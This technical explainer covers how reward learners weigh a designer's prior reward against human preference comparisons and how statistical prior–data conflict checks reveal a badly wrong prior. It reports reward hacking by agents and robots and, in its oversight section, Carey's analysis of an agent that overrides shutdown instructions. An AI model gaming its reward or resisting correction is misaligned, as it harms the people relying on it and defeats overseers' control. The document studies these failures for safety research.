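# Detecting and discounting a badly wrong prior reward during preference learning

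## How a reward learner combines a designer's prior with human preferences

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function calculates the reward as a number from the situation and the agent's action. For a delivery robot, it might add ten points for each parcel delivered and subtract one for each second on the road. If the designer forgot to subtract points for running over flowerbeds, nothing in training would discourage the robot from doing so.

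In preference learning, people compare two behaviours and pick the better one, and an algorithm fits a reward function to many such choices. Because people's time is expensive, many learners start from a function that a designer or a language model wrote beforehand, called the prior reward (or, in several papers, the proxy reward). The true reward is the objective that people actually hold, which the learner never observes directly. A roughly correct prior reward saves a lot of labelling. If the prior reward is badly wrong, the learner needs a way to detect that the preferences contradict it and a rule for discounting it, but the ordinary ways of combining a prior reward with preferences provide neither.

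### Why designers write imperfect rewards

People can often recognise the behaviour they want easily but struggle to specify it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of teaching a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensors, and a simple function that roughly captures the task often produces behaviour that scores well without satisfying anyone. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a driving task whose reward is mean vehicle speed, which is a reasonable proxy for good traffic flow until the vehicles start blocking the highway on-ramps. It also describes a racing agent that circles through checkpoints for points and never finishes the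 race. In both cases, the designers chose sensible quantities but misjudged how an optimiser would behave when maximising their total over a long run.

Language models make similar mistakes. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to write a reward for a simulated two-legged walker. The reward included the right three quantities (forward speed, an upright torso, torso height) but added them, with the two posture terms contributing up to 1.0 of a possible 2.0. A walker that stands still at the right height therefore gets half the maximum reward. The benchmark's own reward multiplies posture by speed, and standing still gets about a sixth of the maximum. Yet on robot-arm tasks, the same procedure produced the best of the three kinds of prior reward they tried, so knowing a prior reward's source is not enough to judge its quality.

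### From choices to a reward

In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and took three to five seconds to answer. To turn answers into numbers, most work in this area uses the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 proposal for ranking things from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

R(A) is the total reward over clip A, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two clips have equal totals, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the clip with the higher total a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, predicting who wins from the gap between two players' ratings.

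The learner then looks for the reward function with the lowest total cross-entropy loss. For each comparison, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward function assigned to the answer the person chose. If the function gave A a probability of 73%, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Minimising the sum of these losses is the same as finding the reward function under which the observed answers are most likely.

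Under this formula, the difference in reward between two options determines the odds that people choose one over the other, so the scale of the prior reward matters. A designer who writes "10 points per unit of speed", thinking only about relative sizes, has implied that people will choose an option that is one unit faster 99.995% of the time. If cross-entropy were the only term in the loss, fitting would rescale the reward. But a prior adds another term, and Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that scale can matter once the loss contains more than cross-entropy.

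People also don't always choose as the formula predicts. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that an answer is random, since human raters make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better. Knox and colleagues question whether people judge a clip by its summed reward. In their data from a grid-world game, choices followed regret (how far a clip falls short of the best available decisions) more closely than summed reward. Either departure from the formula can make a good prior reward look wrong.

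### Three ways for a prior reward to enter

The most explicit way treats the prior reward as the centre of a probability distribution over reward functions. Bayes' rule multiplies this initial belief by the likelihood of the observed choices. If the belief is a normal distribution, the most probable reward function is the one that minimises

cross-entropy loss + (μ/2) × (distance from the prior reward)²

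where the loss is summed over comparisons and μ is one divided by the variance of the prior. A narrow prior means a large μ and a strong pull. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, use a loss of this form, with one extra penalty on large weights, to learn individual people's judgements about films and moral dilemmas. Their centre comes from each participant's own edits to plain-language statements of what the model had inferred, not from a designer, but the arithmetic is the same, and setting μ to zero switches the prior off. In robotics, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, build the initial belief from people's demonstrations of the task and then refine it with comparisons. Their reason for wanting a prior is that one pairwise comparison yields at most one bit of information, far less than a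 demonstration.

A designer can also leave the prior reward as it is and have the learner add a correction to it, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues and Cao and colleagues do. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar method, adding a learned human reward, multiplied by a set weight, to a fixed environment reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that any true reward equals the prior reward plus some correction, and that the designer has to supply only one function, whereas a Bayesian method requires a whole distribution, which most people would struggle to state. The two approaches are closely related, though. Cao and colleagues derive the sum from a normal prior centred on the designer's function, with a squared penalty on the correction that pulls the learned reward toward that function. In their code, they drop the penalty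 and limit the correction at each step to between −1 and 1, so, unlike with the penalty, no number of preferences can fix an error larger than the correction can reach.

In the remaining approach, the prior reward provides only the starting weights. The learner trains a neural network on some earlier source, then continues training it on preferences. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) uses this approach for language models. Its reward model first learns to tell different policies apart, then fits human rankings with a Bradley–Terry-type loss. The loss in the second stage does not refer to the earlier training, whose influence lasts until further training overwrites it.

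In a simulated button-pressing task, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned a reward network on preferences after it had learned from demonstrations, and success stalled at 20%. When they instead kept the demonstration-learned reward fixed and added a correction to it, success reached 100%. During fine-tuning, the gradient, which is the signal that updates the network's weights, fell to almost nothing as soon as they switched from demonstrations to preferences. Because this was one task and the two training stages used different losses, the result shows that fine-tuning can fail but is little evidence of how often it does. By contrast, the language-model work reports that its reward model adapts quickly.

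### A running example

One unknown number is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose an automated shuttle offers pairs of rides that are identical except that one is faster by one unit of speed. Let θ be the reward that passengers attach to that unit. Then

P(faster preferred) = σ(θ)

The designer believes that passengers like speed and writes down the prior θ ~ N(1, 0.25²), a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.25. This means the designer is 95% sure that passengers would pick the faster ride between 62% and 82% of the time. Passengers actually find speed unpleasant. The true θ is −1, so they pick the faster ride 27% of the time.

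We can measure the strength of the designer's prior by the number of comparisons it is worth. The Fisher information measures how much one observation contributes, and for a yes-or-no choice under this model it is σ(θ)(1 − σ(θ)). This equals 0.27 × 0.73, or about 0.197, both at θ = −1 and at the designer's value of 1. Information adds up over comparisons, and on the same scale the prior contributes the inverse of its variance, or 16. The prior therefore carries as much information as 16 / 0.197, or about 81, earlier comparisons in which passengers chose the faster ride 59 times.

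This way of counting comes from clinical trials, where statisticians call the count a prior effective sample size. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues, 2019) compares several definitions, including the ratio above. The definitions agree or nearly agree for the simplest models but can differ considerably for others. The count is approximate here too, because it depends on the value of θ at which the information is evaluated. At θ = 0, where the information is largest, the prior would be worth 64 comparisons.

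Stating a prior's strength as a number is useful because people can argue with the number. Hampson and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials*, asked 15 experts for their beliefs about two treatments for a rare blood-vessel disease in children. The experts understood the strength of a prior when it was expressed as a number of patients, and this led them to temper their joint opinion. Even so, the prior they settled on for the difference between the treatments was worth 39 patients per treatment, while the hypothetical trials used to illustrate its effect had 20. Reward designers seldom see such a figure for their own priors.

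Now suppose 50 passengers' answers come in, in just the proportions that the true θ implies. On their own they give an estimate of −1 with a standard error of 0.32. The ordinary Bayesian answer, the posterior mean, is an average of the designer's value and the passengers' value, weighted by the number of comparisons behind each:

(81 × 1 + 50 × (−1)) / (81 + 50) ≈ +0.24

After 50 answers that mostly favoured the slower ride, the learned reward still has the wrong sign on speed. The learner predicts that passengers will choose the faster ride 56% of the time, and an agent that maximises this reward speeds up.

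| Comparisons so far | Posterior mean of θ | Predicted share choosing the faster ride |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | 73% |
| 10 | +0.78 | 69% |
| 50 | +0.24 | 56% |
| 81 | 0.00 | 50% |
| 200 | −0.42 | 40% |
| 1,000 | −0.85 | 30% |
| Truth | −1.00 | 27% |

These figures come from approximating the likelihood with a normal curve. With the logistic formula itself, the most probable value after 50 comparisons is about +0.16, and it changes sign after about 70 comparisons instead of 81. The approximation slightly understates the influence of the passengers' preferences, but the problem also occurs without it.

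A fixed prior reward with a penalised correction gives the same result, with a correction of −0.76 and a sum of +0.24. With fine-tuning, however, the weight of the prior depends on when training stops. If gradient descent on the 50 answers starts from θ = 1 with a step size of 0.1 on the average loss, θ crosses zero after about 30 steps, and the prior has almost no influence after a few hundred. Expressing the prior's weight as a number of comparisons therefore requires knowing the training schedule as well.

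### Why a normal prior always compromises

The weighted average gives the designer's prior 62% of the weight and the passengers' answers 38%. These weights depend on the width of the prior and on the number and informativeness of the answers, but not on how far apart the two estimates are. If the 50 answers had pointed to −3 with the same standard error, the weights would have been the same and the posterior mean would have been about −0.5, a value that neither the designer nor the passengers had suggested.

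This happens because the logarithm of a normal density is a parabola, so the prior's pull on the estimate grows in proportion to the estimate's distance from the prior's centre. The disagreement between the prior and the data also doesn't make the posterior less certain. In the example, the posterior standard deviation is 0.20, smaller than the designer's original 0.25, and the 95% interval, from −0.15 to 0.62, excludes both the designer's value and the true value. Gagnon, writing about linear regression, calls this outcome "an undesirable compromise".

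Priors with heavier tails behave differently. Neuenschwander and colleagues note that a Student's t prior, for example, loses influence as its conflict with the data grows. So the compromise comes from choosing a normal prior, which designers often do for convenience, and Bayesian reasoning does not require it.

More data would eventually outweigh the prior, but bringing the estimate of a single number within 0.1 of the truth takes roughly 1,500 comparisons. When Cao and colleagues tested their method with real volunteers, they used only 400 comparisons to learn an entire reward function.

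### Why this matters for oversight

An agent that holds its prior too firmly will also discount people who try to stop it. One hopeful line of work had argued the opposite. If an agent is unsure what people value, an order to shut down is evidence that shutting down is the better outcome, and the agent has a reason to comply. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed how much this depends on the agent's model being right. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a setting in which an agent tries to serve a person whose reward it has to infer.)

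Carey's argument uses a small game in which the agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. In one case out of ten, a programming error flips a sign, and the agent computes the risky payoff as 2 + 52θ. It then prefers the risky action whatever the human says, because 2 and 54 both exceed 1. In 5% of cases, the error occurs and θ is 1, so the human loses 50. This contributes an expected loss of 2.5, more than the 2 that the human can gain at best, so the game isn't worth playing whatever strategy the human uses. A shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the agent's faulty calculation ranks shutting down lower than the risky action. Hard-coding obedience to the instruction restores an expected value of 0.9, unless the agent can find a way to avoid the shutdown button.

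Carey's worked games use an error in the reward formula. Carey says that an erroneous prior would cause the same trouble with "trivial modification" but does not work through that case. The two errors differ, because in Carey's game the agent can learn θ perfectly and still do harm, whereas enough answers will correct the shuttle's normal prior. No number of answers will correct a prior that rules out the truth altogether. Even when correction is possible, it may be too slow for an operator who needs the vehicle to slow down today. If the learner counts the instruction as one more comparison, its estimate of θ moves only from 1 to about 0.95.

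Carey also considers an agent that obeys for a trial period, checks whether its model predicted the human's instructions, and defers permanently if it did not. This check would quickly reveal that the shuttle designer's prior was wrong. The check fails when the agent cannot tell two actions apart, one good and one bad, because the agent then scores its own predictions as perfect. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, separately verified module.

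The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether the agent's freedom to overrule people is a feature or a bug, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) relays the point that too much uncertainty about reward makes a system underperform. In the shuttle example, if the designer's standard deviation is widened from 0.25 to 1, the prior is worth about 5 comparisons, and after 50 answers the estimate is −0.82, close to the truth. But if the designer had been right about the passengers, widening the prior would have lost information worth about 76 comparisons.

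## Which errors in a prior reward matter

A prior reward can differ from the true reward in every situation and still lead an agent to behave exactly as people want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore call a reward misspecified only if the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that maximises it earns less true reward than the best possible policy.

This definition depends on the environment. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, describe a user who likes state A best, then B, then C, and a learned reward that also ranks A first but puts C ahead of B. The error does no harm while the agent can reach A, but if A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three. A stricter definition, from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), counts a reward as hackable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order from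 the true reward. Almost every imperfect reward is hackable in this sense, so the definition does little to help a learner decide which priors to distrust.

### Changes that leave the best behaviour intact

Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best. Neither does adding a constant to every step, as long as the task runs indefinitely. (If the task can end early, a constant does matter. A delivery robot that earns a bonus point for every second on the road has a reason never to finish.)

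Potential-based shaping is a less obvious harmless change. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. For the delivery robot, Φ might be minus the number of blocks to the destination. Each block closer then earns about one extra point, and each block further away costs about one. Over a whole run, the additions cancel except for a term that depends on the starting state, which the robot can't change. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that shaping of this form always preserves the optimal policy, and that any other addition can spoil it in some environment.

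To compare two rewards fairly, we have to remove these differences first. To compute Gleave and colleagues' EPIC distance, we convert each reward to a standard form without shaping, then calculate the correlation ρ between the two over a broad sample of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). Adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the correlation, so equivalent rewards are at distance 0 and exact opposites are at distance 1. In the shuttle example, a prior of +3 per unit of speed is at distance 0 from a true reward of +1. A prior of +0.01 is at distance 1 from a true reward of −0.01, although the two numbers are almost equal.

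*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) also removes differences in how a reward is spread over an action's possible outcomes when the average is the same. Its distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies alike. The distance gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, the true reward lost by optimising the wrong function. On 49,152 pairs of random rewards, one version of the distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

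Estimating the distance is harder in continuous environments. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance from the true reward as 0.90 for a shaped copy of it, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for a sign-flipped copy. These estimates rank the three rewards correctly, but the first should have been 0. Computing the distances also requires the true reward, so they are useful mainly on benchmarks.

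### Why a harmless difference can look like a contradiction

Some changes to a reward affect comparisons but not the best behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what unlimited comparisons would reveal about a reward. If people always chose the option with the higher total reward, multiplying the reward by a positive constant wouldn't change their choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people make more mistakes when the options are close in total reward, so the scale can be inferred from how often they make mistakes.

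Suppose passengers like speed with a true θ of 1, but the designer sets it to 10 in the prior. Their answers will contradict the prior's overconfident predictions, yet a shuttle that only maximises reward would drive the same way under either value.

Shaping can cause the same false alarm when people compare short clips, because the additions don't cancel over part of a run. Suppose two clips have equal true reward and start in the same place, but one ends three blocks closer to the destination. The shaped reward scores that clip about 3 higher and predicts that 95% of people will prefer it, when the true figure is 50%. Comparing complete runs from the same starting point avoids this problem.

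### The calibration slope

One number separates a wrong scale from a wrong direction. Let d be the prior reward of option A minus that of option B, and fit b to people's choices in

P(A preferred to B) = σ(b × d)

Medical statisticians use the same quantity, the calibration slope, to check predictions of patients' risk. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) explain that the target slope is 1, and that predictions are too extreme if the slope is below 1 and too moderate if it is above 1. *Perioperative risk scores* gives the example of a model with a low slope that predicts a risk of nearly 100% for patients whose actual risk is 75%. Van Calster and colleagues describe a heart-disease model that had a slope of 0.63 when researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. If a prior reward had that slope, people would prefer an option 87% of the time when the prior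 predicted 95%.

For a prior reward:

- b near 1 means that the direction and scale are both about right.
- b between 0 and 1 means that the direction is right but the differences are too large. (Careless answers also pull b toward 0.)
- b near 0 means that the prior tells us nothing about people's choices.
- A negative b means that people tend to prefer what the prior penalises.

In the running example, the prior gives the faster ride a lead of 1 and the true θ is −1, so b is −1. Flipping the sign of this prior would make it exactly right. A reversed prior therefore still contains useful information once the learner knows it is reversed, unlike a prior with b near 0.

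The slope doesn't identify every kind of error, as these variations on the shuttle show.

| Error | Example | Slope b | Behaviour if the shuttle maximises the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong scale | 10 points per unit of speed instead of 1 | 0.1 | Unchanged |
| Uninformative | Points for the colour of passing cars | Near 0 | Arbitrary |
| Reversed | Points for speed that passengers dislike | Negative | As fast as possible |
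| Missing term | Points for speed, no penalty for harsh braking | Depends on the pairs | Fast, with harsh braking |
| Over-optimistic in a few situations | Correct except for one dangerous shortcut | Can be near 1 | The shortcut on every trip |

A wrong scale is harmless here because speed is the only term. If the reward also had a term for comfort, multiplying only the speed term by 10 would change the trade-off between speed and comfort. A missing term can go unnoticed if the two rides in every pair brake identically. Passengers' answers then give no evidence that the prior ignores braking, and b can be 1.

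A reversed prior is unusual among the errors that researchers study. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues that designers choose rewards that correlate with the true objective under the behaviour they have in mind. It therefore requires a proxy to correlate positively with the true reward in the situations a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. A reversed reward correlates negatively, so it does not qualify as a proxy. It is also easier to catch, because ordinary comparisons contradict it from the start, whereas a hackable proxy matches people's preferences until the agent begins to optimise it.

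A capable agent that maximises an uninformative prior reward can do much more damage than an agent that acts at random. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) illustrates this with two robots. A humanoid robot with an untrained controller falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot maximising an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world to get it. The paper's formal result assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, or across clusters of similar outcomes, so learning about one cluster gives no information about the others. That is a strong assumption, and a shuttle that can only choose its speed has few ways to cause a catastrophe. Still, the argument is a good reason to ignore a prior with b near 0 instead of acting on it until something better is available.

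### How 95% agreement can produce bad behaviour

Van Calster and colleagues warn that a slope near 1 doesn't guarantee good calibration. A prior reward that is miscalibrated despite such a slope can be dangerous, because optimisation changes how often each situation comes up.

Suppose passengers compare 100 pairs of rides and always pick the one they prefer. In 95 pairs, one ride is slow and ordinary, with a prior reward of 0, and the other is good, with a prior reward of 3. These prior rewards match the true ones. In the other five pairs, one ride is ordinary, with a reward of 1, and the other cuts across a crowded square. The prior gives this shortcut a reward of 4 because it is quick, but its true reward is −10.

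The prior agrees with passengers on 95 of the 100 pairs. In every pair it scores one ride 3 higher than the other, which predicts 95% agreement under the Bradley–Terry model, so the slope is 0.98. The five disagreements all involve the shortcut, though there are only about as many as human error would usually produce. A shuttle that maximises the prior will take the shortcut on every trip, for a true reward of −10 each time.

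Many training methods optimise less completely, by penalising the agent for moving too far from its original policy. As Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, explain, the best policy under such a penalty multiplies each outcome's original frequency by an exponential function of its reward, exp(β × reward), then rescales the frequencies to add up to 1. A larger β means stronger optimisation. If the shuttle's original driving produces the 200 rides above, the results are:

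| β | Trips using the shortcut | Average prior reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 1.55 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 6.5% | 2.53 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 12% | 2.98 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 28% | 3.27 | −0.64 |
| 5 | 89% | 3.89 | −8.52 |

The prior reward keeps rising while the true reward rises and then collapses. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern across training methods and model sizes. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, some imperfect proxy can improve on the uninformed starting point if the agent optimises it only slightly. But even while the true reward is rising, the shortcut becomes more common from the first step, because its prior reward of 4 is above the average of the rides it replaces.

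Luo and colleagues found this effect in a robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They used a learned reward model that scores camera images. It scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer, which is barely better than chance. Wrong-drawer runs were only about a sixth of all failures before training, so they had little effect on the overall figure.

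After training on this reward, successes rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised successes by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. Anyone who checked only the reward model's accuracy and the robot's success rate would have missed the problem. Luo and colleagues also used the comparison with competing outcomes to predict, before training, which of three block-stacking set-ups would go wrong. The share of runs that stacked the wrong block rose from 20% to 69% in the set-up they picked and didn't rise in the other two.

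A small change can repair an error of this kind. In the shuttle example, lowering the score of one manoeuvre is enough. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues base their repair method on this possibility, and argue that over-optimistic rewards account for most known examples of reward hacking.

### Errors that do no harm

Some errors don't need repair at all. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, classify errors by their effect on policy gradient, the standard way to train language models by reinforcement learning. In the simplest version of their model, the score that determines an output's probability changes at a rate equal to

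current probability × (reward − current average reward)

An output becomes more likely when its reward is above average, and its probability rises faster if it is already common. This leads to several kinds of error.

The well-known harmful error is giving a bad output a higher reward than the best output. Giving a bad output a middling reward can also do harm if that output starts out more common than the best one, because training may then get stuck on it.

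Errors that give an output less than the average reward at the start of training are usually harmless, because the output wasn't going to become more common anyway. The exception is when that output is the best one. Errors on very rare outputs are also harmless, but in Shang and colleagues' proof, how rare the output has to be depends exponentially on the length of training. A dangerous shortcut that is rare enough to ignore in a short run may not be rare enough in a long one.

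An error in the reward can even help training. In one simulation by Shang and colleagues, the best output had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. When the mediocre output started out much more common than the best, training on the true reward stalled on the mediocre output. Training on an incorrect reward, which gave the mediocre output −1, converged directly on the best. A STARC distance would count this change as an error, since it alters the ranking of policies. The results are compatible because STARC bounds the worst case over all pairs of policies, while the simulation follows one algorithm from one starting point.

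Their proofs cover a simple policy with a single input and exact gradients, but they found a similar effect when they trained a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to satisfy two constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each sometimes taught the model only the easy one, while rewarding only fully correct answers taught it both.

Shang and colleagues then adjusted the accuracy score for reward models to ignore mistakes among outputs with below-average reward. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using a separate reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The adjusted score usually predicted the improvement in true reward better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy on examples from the training set predicted the improvement much better than accuracy on a public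 benchmark, so it matters which comparisons people judge as well as how many the reward model gets right.

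## Testing whether feedback contradicts the prior

A learner can test a prior reward by working out which answers people would probably give if the prior were right, then checking how unusual their actual answers are compared with those predictions. If the answers are very surprising under the prior, statisticians call this prior–data conflict. The updated estimate alone doesn't reveal a conflict. After 50 comparisons in the shuttle example, the learner's estimate of θ is +0.24, give or take 0.20, and both numbers would be the same if the designer and the passengers had agreed on +0.24 all along.

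### Box's predictive check

The statistician George Box proposed the standard test in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980). Before collecting any data, we average the model's predictions over the prior:

p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ

This prior predictive distribution gives a probability to every possible set of answers y. The p-value is the total probability of all the sets that are no more likely than the one observed. A very small p-value means that either something improbable happened or the model is wrong.

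Box (1982), in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, gives an example with ten trials and a prior centred on a 20% success rate, about as strong as evidence from 20 earlier trials. Three successes give a p-value of 0.42, which is no reason to doubt the prior. Eight successes give 0.0013. The posterior then looks like neither the prior nor the data, but we notice this only because the problem has one unknown and we can plot it. Box points out that calculating the posterior would not reveal the problem, since we assume the model is right when we calculate it.

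A normal approximation reduces the check to one line of arithmetic. Penn (2026), in *bayprior*, includes it in a software package for clinical trials:

z = (estimate − prior mean) / √(prior variance + standard error²)

The denominator accounts for the designer's uncertainty about θ and the noise in a limited number of answers. For the shuttle after 50 comparisons, z is −2 / √(0.25² + 0.32²), or about −4.9. If the designer's prior were right, a gap this large would occur less than one time in a million.

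| Comparisons | z | p-value | Posterior mean of θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.9 | 0.05 | +0.88 |
| 10 | −2.6 | 0.008 | +0.78 |
| 20 | −3.6 | 0.0004 | +0.61 |
| 50 | −4.9 | 0.0000008 | +0.24 |
| 200 | −6.7 | below 10⁻¹⁰ | −0.42 |

With the usual threshold of 0.05, the learner could detect the conflict after about six answers, but it needs 70 or 80 to get the sign of θ right. The approximation is somewhat rough for so few answers. If 3 of the first 10 passengers choose the faster ride, the exact p-value is 0.009.

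Penn's package reports five measures of conflict, including the p-value converted to bits (the shuttle's 20 bits are as surprising as 20 heads in a row). Penn warns that all five depend on the same distance between prior and data, so their warnings are not independent evidence. One measure, the surprise index, divides this distance by the prior's standard deviation alone. For an estimate of −1, the index would be 8 whether the estimate came from five passengers or five thousand, so it can't distinguish a conflict from noise.

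Fitting the reward first and then checking whether the fitted model reproduces the answers is too lenient a test. As Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues (2013) explain in *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis*, this test uses the data twice, once to fit the model and once to check it. For the shuttle after 50 comparisons, it gives a p-value of about 0.001, roughly a thousand times larger than Box's.

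### Separating a bad prior from a bad model of answers

Surprising answers can also mean that the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns rewards into choice probabilities, doesn't describe how people choose. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, distinguish this kind of problem from a bad prior because the two need different remedies. Enough data will eventually outweigh a bad prior but won't fix a wrong formula.

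Evans and Moshonov solve this by applying Box's check only to a minimal sufficient statistic, the shortest summary that keeps all the information in the data about θ. For the shuttle, this is the number of passengers who chose the faster ride. They prove that once we know this summary, the probabilities of the remaining details are the same under every prior, so the order of the answers, for example, can't count for or against the designer's belief about speed.

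Including those details can hide a conflict completely. Suppose all 50 passengers choose the faster ride, when the designer's prior leads us to expect about 36. Under the prior, this exact sequence of answers is more probable than any other single sequence, so Box's check on the full sequence gives a p-value of 1. The same check on the count gives about 1 in 100,000. *A limit result for the prior predictive applied to checking for prior-data conflict* also gives an example in which the full-data check is unsuitable for judging a prior.

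The leftover details can still help check the formula. If the first 25 passengers all chose the faster ride and the next 25 all chose the slower one, no single value of θ would explain the pattern, whatever the designer's prior. Evans and Moshonov therefore check the formula first, and the prior only if the formula passes. Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, recommend the same order for normally distributed data, starting with the residuals (the gaps between the observations and the fitted values).

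Evans and Moshonov also hold fixed any feature of the data whose distribution doesn't depend on θ. So if someone chose the pairs of rides in advance, we should simulate answers to those same pairs. Otherwise an unusual selection of pairs could look like a fault in the prior.

Box doubted that we can ever fully separate errors in the prior from errors in the rest of the model, because the same assumption can often go in either part. For example, a learner might assume that 10% of answers are random. We can write this into the choice formula, or treat the error rate as an unknown with a prior fixed at 10%. Both versions make the same predictions, but a wrong error rate counts as a bad formula in the first and a bad prior in the second. The reliability of a conflict test for the prior reward therefore depends on how accurate our assumptions are about the people answering, including their error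 rate.

### Measuring how far beliefs move

We can also measure conflict by how much the data change the learner's beliefs. *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (Nott, Wang and colleagues, 2016) uses a family of measures that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average, over the posterior, of the logarithm of the posterior density divided by the prior density, and it is zero if the data change nothing. To check whether the change is suspiciously large, we simulate many sets of answers from the prior predictive distribution, compute the divergence for each, and count how many are at least as large as the divergence for the real answers.

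In the shuttle example, the divergence after 50 comparisons is 4.7 nats (a nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms). It would average 0.24 if the prior were right. The p-value matches the one from the z formula, as Nott and colleagues prove for a normal prior and normal data with known variance. The results can differ for other models. With 100 yes-or-no trials and a prior that treats every success rate as equally likely, one test in their family finds a conflict at the 0.05 level when at least 99 trials have the same outcome. Evans and Moshonov's test never does, and Nott and colleagues concede that the result seems strange.

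Using the divergence doesn't require identifying a sufficient statistic. The divergence depends on the data only through the posterior, so details that don't bear on θ don't affect it.

### Aiming the check at a particular fault

An overall test can reveal that a prior is wrong without showing where. Nott, Seah and colleagues (2019), in *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking*, make the prior one member of a larger family, indexed by a number γ, and ask whether moving along the family would make the data more probable. Their statistic is the rate at which the log probability of the data changes with γ, measured at the original prior. This equals

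S = posterior average of d/dγ log g(θ | γ)

where g is the prior density. A sample from the ordinary posterior is enough to compute S, and simulated data sets again provide the standard for judging its size.

For the shuttle, let γ be the prior variance. If the designer is right, S then averages 0 with a standard deviation of about 4. After 50 comparisons, S is 71, so a wider prior would explain the answers much better. If γ instead multiplies the prior mean, S is −12, and the negative sign means the mean should move down. This second version tests whether the calibration slope is 1. With one unknown, both versions give the same p-value as before. With several, we could use one expansion for the speed term and another for the comfort term.

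Choosing a suitable family can make the test more powerful. Nott and colleagues tried the test on the LASSO, a prior widely used in regression to push most coefficients toward zero. In simulations, a test based on a family with different tail shapes compared well with an existing test based on kurtosis, and was better in some cases with more observations than coefficients. In an example from quantum physics, they simulated data from two expanded families, and in each case the test built from the matching family was more effective. To choose a suitable family, a designer therefore has to anticipate how the prior might be wrong.

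A check on overall agreement would miss the dangerous shortcut in the previous section, because the prior reward agreed with passengers as often as it predicted. But the prior gave the shortcut a 95% chance of winning each of its five comparisons, and it lost all five. If the prior were right, the probability of that would be less than 1 in 3 million. A check limited to rides with the shortcut would catch the error immediately. If we searched thousands of groups of rides for the worst one, however, we would need a much stricter threshold, because some groups will look bad by chance.

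*Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (Yang, Nott and Presanis, 2025) extends these scores to models that combine several data sources. It builds on node-splitting, which Presanis and colleagues had developed for such models. Node-splitting makes two copies of a shared unknown, estimates each from a different part of the evidence, and checks whether their difference is compatible with zero. In the shuttle example, the two estimates would be the designer's N(1, 0.25²) and the passengers' N(−1, 0.32²), and the test would again give z = −4.9.

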